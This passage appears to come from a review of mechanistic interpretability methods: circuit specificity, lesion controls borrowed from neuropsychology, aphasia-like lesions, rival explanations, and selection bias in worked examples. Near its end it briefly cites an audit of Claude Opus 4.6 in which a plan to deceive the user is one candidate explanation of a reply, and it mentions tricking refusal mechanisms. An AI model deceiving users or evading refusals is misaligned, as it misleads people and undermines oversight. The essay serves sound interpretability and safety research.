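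The average gap of 5.4 points is not close to the gap in any of the five models. The gap is about 13 points in each of the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

Coarse circuits fail to dissociate the tasks largely because they contain the same parts. In one Llama model, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. These shared parts resemble the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three Atari games. The choice of method affected which parts a circuit contained more than the choice of task did. The average overlap (shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit) was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

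Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and ablated the parts of the model that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. For every task except addition, this harmed other tasks at least about as much as the task whose circuit was ablated. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. Addition therefore dissociates from the other tasks in one direction only. A double dissociation would also require an ablation that damaged another task but largely spared addition.

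### Did the circuit matter at all?

Disabling a tenth of a model is likely to do harm wherever the damage falls. To allow for this, Li and Subramani also ablated a random set of parts from outside each circuit, matched to it in number and type, and calculated

necessity = (accuracy after the random ablation − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

If a model scores 100% intact, 90% after the random ablation and 30% after the circuit is ablated, necessity is 0.6. Neuron circuits averaged about 0.5 under both methods. Coarse circuits averaged 0.56 under EAP-IG but 0.11 under RelP. Most circuits therefore contribute more to their task than random parts do, including many that contribute just as much to other tasks. A researcher who made only this comparison could easily mistake a part that every task depends on for the mechanism of one task.

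For some coarse circuits, a fair control may not exist. The addition circuit that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a control drawn from the rest of the model could contain only attention heads. Such circuits may seem important partly because they contain MLP blocks. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares circuits with one another.

The Dallas diagram consists of features, not neurons or heads, so Li and Subramani's smaller experiment with features is especially relevant. They studied Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activity as a small number of active features. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3% for feature circuits and 9.4% for neuron circuits in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition.

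In the prompts similar to the sentence about Mary and John, 256 features recurred at least half the time. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%, while ablating the most important features for each prompt divided the probability of the right name by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the wording of the template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher who kept only the recurring features would therefore have discarded the ones that select the name.

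This makes the low reuse of neurons and features harder to interpret. A list of shared parts cannot show whether the model solves each problem differently or follows one procedure with different contents, as seems to happen with the Dallas and Oakland prompts. The experiments also leave out multi-step tasks and models with more than 4 billion parameters, so they do not directly measure anything like two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

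Another study seems at first to contradict the finding about neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each point, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did this separately for each half of the pairs, and the two lists of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the point of grammar.

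The two results are compatible because each list summarises 500 pairs, and two such summaries can agree closely even if individual sentences vary a great deal. Li and Subramani's measure of reuse compares a single prompt with the group, which is closer to generalising from a worked example. The studies also examined different units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the individual numbers that layers pass to one another, not MLP neurons.

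Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy on that point of grammar by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop again varied widely between models, from 0.76% in a DeepSeek model to 20.91% in a Gemma model. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and "books", relied on many of the same units.

### Grammar and knowledge

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network that responds to words and sentences but not to arithmetic or logic. This inspired the idea that language models might also develop separate mechanisms for formal abilities, such as grammar, and functional abilities, such as reasoning and recalling facts. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.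 Their formal tasks included giving the plural of an invented word such as "trult". Their functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box.

They reversed the usual lesion. Instead of disabling a circuit, they kept it and replaced everything else with activity from an altered prompt. If *m* is the intact model's score, *m*(0) its score with everything replaced, and *m*(*C*) its score with only circuit *C* left alone, then

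faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(0)) / (*m* − *m*(0)).

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. These circuits contained, on average, about 0.7% to 3% of the model's connections. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Clinicians can't run a similar test, because it would require a patient with only one small network of the brain left.

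Comparing circuits by their connections gave Hanna and colleagues little evidence of a language network. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, and every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. The evidence was stronger when they ran the circuits on other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction, between formal and functional tasks. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons.

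They suggest that models have a pool of formal mechanisms and that a given task can use different ones. That would explain how two circuits can share few connections and still partly substitute for each other. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another, so the dissociation is a difference between poor performance and almost none.

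Hanna and colleagues also explain why a random control can be unfair even when it is the right size. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) selected neurons that respond differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, and found that ablating them harmed language performance. But a few neurons in a layer can be up to 20 times as active as the others, and disturbing them can severely damage everything the model does. A search for large differences tends to pick these neurons, while a random sample would contain few of them. Ablating the selected neurons would therefore do more harm than ablating the random sample, whether or not the selected neurons had anything to do with language.

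Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a similar search but checked whether highly active neurons dominated it. They repeated the search on grammatical sentences only, after randomly labelling half of them "ungrammatical". If highly active neurons dominated, they should have turned up in both halves of these data too, but the lists overlapped by only about 1%.

### Opposite aphasias in the same heads

People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and limited grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Several groups have tried to produce both patterns in language models.

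In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with one of two types of aphasia, and noted which units contributed most to the training. They then disabled up to 2% of these units in the original models and scored the damaged models on a text version of a clinical test that runs from 0 to 100. The intact models scored about 94 or 95, barely above the 93.8 below which a person counts as having aphasia.

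Lesions of the selected units lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In the ordinary transformer, Broca and Wernicke lesions eventually lowered it by similar amounts, while in the mixture-of-experts model the Wernicke lesion lowered it faster. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model separates the two functions better. But a faster fall in one total score shows that a lesion did more damage, and a double dissociation needs at least two scores. The researchers also give sample answers that differ in kind, but only as illustrations.

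Roll and colleagues found that attention damage and MLP damage differed in the kind of symptom they produced, but the difference was small. For example, damage to MLP blocks shifted answers towards unclear meaning by 2.2 percentage points. None of the 255 expert-annotated model texts met the researchers' rule for a classical syndrome, while 50 of 306 human texts did. Damaged models often fell into repetitive loops, a symptom about four times as common in their answers as in the human texts.

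*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier trained on patients' transcripts to search for lesions in 11 models. The researchers asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They ablated each attention head alone, ranked the heads by how Broca-like or Wernicke-like the answer became, and disabled more and more of them until the classifier was more than 50% confident of the target type. They then restored every head that didn't need to be disabled. This procedure produced a Broca-like answer in 15 of 22 combinations of model and prompt, and a Wernicke-like answer in 17.

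Lesions that cause opposite syndromes may not act on separate mechanisms. Where a model had both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion for the same prompt, the two shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and in total three times as many heads as chance would predict. If disabling a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually also made the answer more Wernicke-like (median correlation 0.93). On other prompts, the damaged models' language was generally worse, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had found a set of heads whose removal made one answer look Broca-like, but these results give little reason to call them the model's grammar heads.

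The researchers also found that restoring a single head often undid a lesion, and concluded that the lesion's heads act together as a circuit. Their search partly guaranteed this finding, because it had already excluded every head that made no difference. As with the Dallas prompt, some of the evidence for the conclusion was a product of the method.

They had more success with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity instead of disabling anything. To make the Broca pattern, they averaged the model's activity while it read transcripts from patients with Broca's aphasia, and subtracted its average activity on transcripts from healthy speakers. They made a Wernicke pattern in the same way. Two experts then judged answers to prompts that had played no part in choosing where and how strongly to steer:

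| | At least one expert judged it Broca-like | At least one expert judged it Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 answers | 9 of 76 answers |
| Steered towards Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 answers | 44 of 77 answers |

This is a clear crossover on new prompts, yet the two patterns are nearly the same. Their median cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model, where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction. A double dissociation can therefore come from a small difference between two otherwise similar interventions. Because the patterns come from patients' transcripts, the result may show only that a model can imitate both kinds of speech. It doesn't identify a part of the model that normally keeps speech grammatical or meaningful.

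In the last experiment, the researchers tried to undo each lesion by removing the corresponding pattern from the damaged model's activity. The answer stopped looking like the target aphasia for 53 of 54 lesions, but removing a random pattern did the same for 50 or 51 of them, so the result is weak evidence that the lesions were undone. Nearly all the answers that no longer looked like the target aphasia were also gibberish of a kind that no patient produces.

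### Random lesions as control subjects

Models with random lesions can serve as controls for a damaged model, much as healthy people serve as controls for a patient. None of these studies develops the parallel, and it is inexact because randomly lesioned models are more like patients with damage elsewhere than like healthy people. That makes them more useful here than an intact model, which cannot show how much harm to expect from damage of a given size.

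A single random lesion is as weak a control as a single healthy volunteer. With a handful, researchers could borrow Crawford and Howell's test, which allows for a small control group. But random lesions usually cost only computing time, so it is often simpler to make hundreds of them and count. If *k* out of *n* random lesions have at least as large an effect as the lesion of interest, then

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

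If four of 999 random lesions do as much harm as the lesion being tested, *p* is 0.005. Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew four random lesions for each model, so *p* could not fall below 0.2 for a single point of grammar in a single model. Their overall comparison is much stronger because it combines 67 points of grammar and seven models.

To test for a dissociation, researchers should compare the gap in harm between two tasks, not just the harm to one, with what random lesions produce. Suppose a lesion lowers a model's score by 40 points on one task and 10 on another. If random lesions of the same size typically produce a gap of 25 points, most of the 30-point gap reflects the fragility of one task. The random lesions should also match the real one in the type of component, and preferably in depth and typical activity. When no match exists, as with the circuit that contained every MLP block,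 researchers can use the circuits for other tasks as the comparison instead.

A lesion that harms one task more than every random lesion tested may still have damaged something that all tasks need. Testing a second task can reveal this. If the second task is spared, it may just be easier, and another lesion that harms the second task but spares the first guards against that explanation.

For the Dallas example, the extra tasks could be two simple prompts. "The state containing Dallas is" requires Texas but no capital, while "The capital of France is" requires a capital but not Texas. If the labels on the diagram are right, inhibiting the "Texas" features should make the model fail on the Dallas prompt but not on the France prompt. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features should do the opposite, and inhibiting random groups of equally active features should rarely produce either pattern. If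 the model still answered "Paris" with its "say a capital" features inhibited, the label would probably be too broad, and those features might help produce only the capitals of American states.

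## Whether the account of the one example is correct

An account of a single prompt can be wrong even if it leads to the right answer. Suppose one researcher thinks that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas sentence by going through the state, and another thinks it picks the state capital nearest to the city. For three cities, the two procedures give these answers:

| City in the sentence | Capital of the city's state | Nearest state capital |
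|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Austin | Austin |
| Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| El Paso | Austin | Santa Fe |

A prompt about El Paso can distinguish the two procedures, which give the same answers for Dallas and Oakland. El Paso is at the western tip of Texas, much closer to the capital of New Mexico than to Austin. The feature swap also counts against the nearest-capital procedure, which would still have given "Austin".

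Other rivals are harder to separate, because they give the same answer on every possible input and differ only in their intermediate steps.

### One small network, 45,702 explanations

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and to answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another is to check whether the first input alone is 1 and whether the second alone is, and to answer 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods give the right answer for every input, so a researcher has to look for the intermediate results inside a network to tell which one it uses.

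In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria can settle such a question. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

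The same neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activity is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one input is 1, and 2 if both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, while a researcher who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will conclude that it detects whether both are.

In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started instead from two candidate procedures and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the procedure, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. This test is a form of activation patching, so it provides stronger evidence than activity alone. Even so, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each procedure.

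Some of these 45,702 explanations may differ only slightly, and the same procedure in a different set of neurons counts as a different explanation. But preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. So more varied demands on a network seem to leave less room for rival explanations. That is encouraging for language models, which have to do a great many things, but a worked example may check an explanation against only one of them. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. After a researcher has seen the output for *r* of the four input pairs,

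2^(4 − *r*)

functions remain possible. One observation leaves eight. All four observations leave only XOR, and Méloux and colleagues still count 56 different formulas for it that a network of this depth could implement.

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, and results from such tiny networks may not carry over. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The evidence from language models is less direct. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits with little overlap for the same task, and circuits change when researchers resample the prompts.

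### A diagram of a substitute

An attribution graph can also be wrong because it describes the substitute network. Error terms guarantee that this network's output matches the model's, even when its features are wrong. Suppose one number in an MLP block's output should be 10. If the features supply 7, the error term is 3. If they supply only 2, the error term is 8, and the total is still 10. So the matching output is no evidence that the features are right, and the size of the error terms is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues cannot interpret these terms, but include them to show how incomplete an explanation is.

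Leaving such errors uncorrected can make a model's predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activity at one layer with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders then available. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Those were older tools of a different design, but the estimate was for a single layer, and a circuit of features needs such tools at many layers.

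The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head attended to that word rather than another. If that choice is the interesting part of a computation, the graph leaves it out. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) is trying to fill this gap in GPT-2 by training additional networks that reproduce the attention weights from features too.

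Grouping features by hand can also hide conflicts between them. If one feature in a group adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 2, a diagram of the group shows only the net increase of 1. Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feature on the Dallas prompt that lowers the score for "Austin". They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role. They describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications", and another team could reasonably sort the same features into different groups.

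### Matching a claim to its evidence

Interventions on the real model can expose some of these errors, but they too support only certain claims. In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims on the first rung are about association, or which things tend to occur together. Claims on the second are about what happens when someone changes one of those things. Claims on the third are counterfactual, about what would have happened in a particular instance if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

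The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in a layer predicts refusals, researchers still have not shown that the layer produces them. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal on the prompts they tested. Other mechanisms may also contribute, and the effect may not extend to new attempts to trick the model.

Joshi and colleagues do not discuss the Dallas prompt, but it is easy to sort its evidence in the same way:

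| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features are active | The model's activity contains information about Texas | Whether the model uses this information |
| Inhibiting "Dallas" features makes the model name other capitals | The answer depends on these features on this prompt | Whether the model also relies on something else |
| Swapping Texas features for California ones produces "Sacramento" | These features can determine whose capital the model names | Whether the same features do this on other prompts |

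Researchers often write as if they had more evidence than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, a paper describes "the circuit" for a behaviour when its experiments show only that a circuit exists. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues concede that using such verbs may just be the field's convention.

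They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun it with one component changed. The researcher must still decide what to hold fixed, a difficulty that Joshi and colleagues stress. An ablation may have a different effect when later layers can compensate than when the researcher freezes them. If the researcher states that choice, a worked example can support a counterfactual claim about its own prompt, but it provides little evidence about other prompts.

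### Heads that passed three tests and failed a fourth

Perhaps several kinds of evidence together could establish what a component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put this to the test with attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts asked for simple computations of five kinds: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke asked four questions about the heads:

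1. Necessity: does disabling them harm one kind of prompt more than the others?
2. Decodability: can a simple classifier tell from their activity what the prompt is asking for?
3. Reversal: after an ablation, does restoring their original activity on the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Transfer: if the researcher moves their activity into a prompt that asks for a different computation, does the model carry out the original one?

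Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Disabling the five selected heads typically divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5 on clock-time prompts, and by no more than about 1.6 on any other kind of prompt. The leading head mattered mainly while the model was reading the question. Restoring its activity during that stage repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% during the answer.

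Quirke then moved this head's activity from prompts about adding times to matching prompts about subtracting them, and the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose even more, by 1.338, when the activity came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. So the head seems to carry something broader about the context of the question than the instruction to add.

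Quirke reports that eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests and went on to the fourth, but none transferred its computation cleanly. Some had almost no effect. For example, one Llama head fully repaired the damage on digit problems but changed the score by only 0.001 when its activity was moved to another prompt. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

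These failures would mean little if the method could never detect a transfer. Quirke checked this with a function vector, a pattern of activity already known to represent a task. Adding it to Qwen's activity raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that did not specify the task. It never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which was the harder condition the heads were tested under. In a tiny network trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. But only one of three training runs produced a network with a suitable pattern to move.

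The study shows that the first three kinds of evidence do not guarantee the fourth, but it does not rule out that something in these models carries a portable instruction. The clock-time head may have been an unlikely candidate for carrying one. It is in the first layer, where heads can only move information about the tokens themselves because no earlier layer has computed anything.

The swap on the Dallas prompt resembles Quirke's fourth test, and the California features passed it. A matched control would insert Texas features from a sentence about Houston. If the features represent the state, the answer should remain "Austin".

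### Features or neurons

The account of how a model handles a prompt also depends on the units researchers choose. The Dallas diagram consists of features, in line with Anthropic's (2023) view that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns.

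Several researchers challenged this view in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a neuron's apparently unrelated responses usually turn out to be related. For example, one neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that the figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job.

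Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two contexts that look unrelated, the Gospels and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

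If neurons are good units, a worked example that uses them can avoid part of the substitution problem. Neurons belong to the model itself, so nobody has to train a second network to approximate them and then correct its errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing circuits through neurons and reports that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do.

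Neurons still have to be few enough to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 models and counted how many neurons each needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Those neurons support the model's predictions on general text, so explaining one answer might take far fewer. But if it takes even a hundredth as many, researchers will have to prune and group them much as they do with features.

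Some writers take positions in between. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping patterns in the lists of numbers that layers pass to one another, but not in the neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that what researchers conclude about neurons depends on which prompts they test. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text might fail on the unusual prompt that an auditor most wants to explain.

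### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to these problems is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control what a model does. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more realist position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well a proposed explanation fits a model is a well-defined question.

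Joshi and colleagues object that success on the tested prompts does not show when a method will stop working. For instance, after researchers edit a fact in a model, the old answer can return when someone rephrases the question. The pragmatic reply is convincing if the rival explanations predict the same results wherever anyone will use them. The two procedures for finding a capital don't meet this condition, because they give different results for El Paso.

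Rival explanations can also matter when they predict the same output. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a plan to deceive the user and reliance on an answer calculated in advance could each have produced the same reply about 491. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose models fully to work that is useful for safety now, including investigating what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Such investigations need the correct account of one event, so a team that focuses on usefulness still has to choose between rival explanations.

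Both sides should accept a prediction that researchers write down before they intervene. Such a prediction can prove an explanation false, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, and pragmatists want explanations to yield predictions. The prediction should be specific. "The answer will change" is weak, because many kinds of damage would change the answer. "The answer will be Sacramento" is much stronger, because a disrupted model that named another state capital at random would pick Sacramento only one time in 49.

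Even this does not rule out some other explanations. The California features might simply promote the word "Sacramento", whatever the question is. This could be tested by swapping the California features into a sentence about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The two-step account predicts that the model would then answer "Los Angeles", but if the features only promote "Sacramento", it would still answer "Sacramento".

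A pragmatist would also compare an explanation with other tools for the same job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A fair test for the dispute over units is whether someone can predict a unit's activity on new text from its description. Tigges and colleagues gave descriptions of neurons to a second model, which distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activity word by word. The simulation undid 73% of the damage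 that such a replacement could have repaired.

Researchers should also run the same tests on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues note that automated descriptions can score highly even on random structure, so a high score alone does not show that researchers have found something the model learned. A random network can still contain units that respond to particular words, because different words enter it as different lists of numbers. Descriptions of a trained model therefore have to score clearly higher than descriptions of the random network. The comparison is most informative for abstract units such as "say a capital", which there is no reason to expect in a random network.

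## How the example was chosen

Researchers rarely pick their examples at random. They usually look at several prompts and write up the ones where they found something. An account of the Dallas prompt could therefore be completely accurate and still give a false impression of how the model handles other questions. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "success cases" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

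That quarter measures how often the method was useful across many kinds of prompts, not how common two-step reasoning or any other mechanism is. For every success there were, on average, about three prompts that the researchers could not explain to their satisfaction. The explained prompts may also be the ones that the model handles most simply, in which case a collection of successes would make its workings look simpler than they usually are.

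Lindsey and colleagues tried to choose which cases to study before running their validation experiments, so the swap from Texas to California could have failed on an example they already wanted to use. If they had run the experiments first and kept only the examples that passed, the published examples would all have passed because of how they were chosen. Choosing first fully prevents this selection effect only if they would also have published a failure.

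### One success in how many tries?

Suppose a mechanism operates on a share *p* of prompts, and researchers want to know whether *p* is 0.25 or 0.05. Assume for simplicity that their method always finds the mechanism when it operates and never finds it otherwise. If they pick one prompt at random and find the mechanism, the result favours the higher figure by 0.25 / 0.05, or 5 to 1.

If they instead try *n* prompts and publish a success, the relevant probability is that of finding at least one, which is

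1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Prompts tried | Chance of a success if *p* = 0.25 | Chance of a success if *p* = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 50 | more than 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The published example could be the same in every row, so readers can't tell how much it favours the higher prevalence unless they know how many prompts the researchers tried.

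They also need to know how many tries succeeded. If the mechanism turned up on exactly one prompt out of ten, the ratio is

5 × (0.75 / 0.95)^9 ≈ 0.6,

so the evidence now favours the lower prevalence, by about 1.7 to 1. If it turned up on four of the ten, the evidence favours the higher prevalence by about 150 to 1. A paper that presents one success and leaves out the count is compatible with both.

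Trying many prompts is easy. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes. Selection can also happen unintentionally. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen reported in their part of *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by several research groups, that one public website held over 7,000 attribution graphs. If one graph in a thousand looked meaningful by accident, about seven of these would. Each might belong to someone who had tried only a few prompts and saw no reason to doubt the result. Readers can allow for this more easily when researchers report how many graphs they searched, as Patel, Zhang and Hu did in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) for a search that narrowed 1,000 automatically labelled graphs to two interesting ones.

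### Missed or absent

When researchers fail to find a mechanism, either it was not operating or their method missed it. If *s* is again the chance of detecting something that is there, and false alarms are rare, then

share of prompts on which researchers find it = *p* × *s*.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. They would get this result if the model planned every rhyme and their method detected half of the plans, or if the model planned half of its rhymes and their method detected them all. The model therefore planned rhymes in between about 50% and 100% of those poems.

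The reason for the failures can reverse a conclusion. Take the researchers who found the mechanism on one prompt in ten, and suppose that their method detects it only half the time. The ratio becomes

5 × (0.875 / 0.975)^9 ≈ 1.9,

which favours the higher prevalence again.

Researchers can sometimes check why their method found nothing. Patel and colleagues used a language model to group the features in attribution graphs. For three of 100 questions about capitals, it produced no group for the intermediate step, such as the state. The researchers found suitable features in two of those three graphs, which the automatic grouping had missed. The third graph had none, but the model being studied may still have taken the step, because pruning could have removed the features from the graph, or the substitute network might never have learned them.

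When researchers cannot check a result directly, they can use a positive control, something they know is present and that a working method should detect. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a language model choosing between paths represents the path it does not take. In the first test, a decoder trained on the model's activity to identify the unchosen path scored 2% on 293 pairs of cases, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. In a later test that passed its positive controls, the decoder was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

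Sion does not conclude that the model ignores the other path. A failure to detect something counts against the particular instrument and the cases it was used on, but does not automatically show that the target is absent from the model. Sion calls this the "detection–absence asymmetry". The positive controls make a broken instrument a less likely explanation, but an instrument that can detect one thing may still miss another.

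### Patients with unusually pure deficits

Neuropsychology has the same selection problem. A patient who can no longer read but still recognises faces and objects is much more likely to be described in a paper than one who has trouble with all three. Published cases of people who had lost only reading (pure alexia) or only face recognition (pure prosopagnosia) became some of the strongest evidence that the brain handles words and faces separately. But they could not show how often damage to the same areas has such selective effects.

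Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, recruited 64 people based on where their brain damage was, regardless of their symptoms. Each had had a single stroke at least nine months earlier, affecting the area supplied by the posterior cerebral artery. This area includes the underside of the brain towards the back, where much of visual recognition takes place. The damage was on the left in 32 patients, on the right in 23 and on both sides in nine.

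Rice and colleagues gave the patients and 46 healthy people of similar age closely matched tests of words, objects and faces. In one test, participants saw an item and then judged whether a second picture, in a different size, showed the same one. In others, they named what they saw, or told real words from invented ones, real objects from composites and famous faces from unknown ones. The researchers combined the results into one score for each category and used Crawford's methods to compare each patient with the healthy group, allowing for age.

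| Categories with a significant deficit | Number of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 15 |
| All three | 22 |

All six patients with a single deficit had trouble with words, rather than faces or objects. Five of them met the criteria for a classical dissociation between words and both other categories. If the researchers had published only these six cases, readers would not have seen the 58 patients without a selective reading problem.

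The paper's title is right about pure deficits, but uneven deficits were common. Of the 43 patients with at least one deficit, 34 showed a dissociation between at least two categories. How exceptional dissociations are therefore depends on whether the term means that only one category is impaired or that one is significantly worse than another.

The absence of face-only deficits is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 4.6% of such patients had one, a sample of 64 would still contain none about one time in 20. Rice and colleagues add that strokes in this artery may tend to spare a region critical for faces, because it lies on the border with another artery's territory. Pure face blindness more often follows other kinds of brain injury. Word deficits may also have been easier to detect, because healthy adults all read single words quickly and accurately, so even a slightly slower patient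 stands out.

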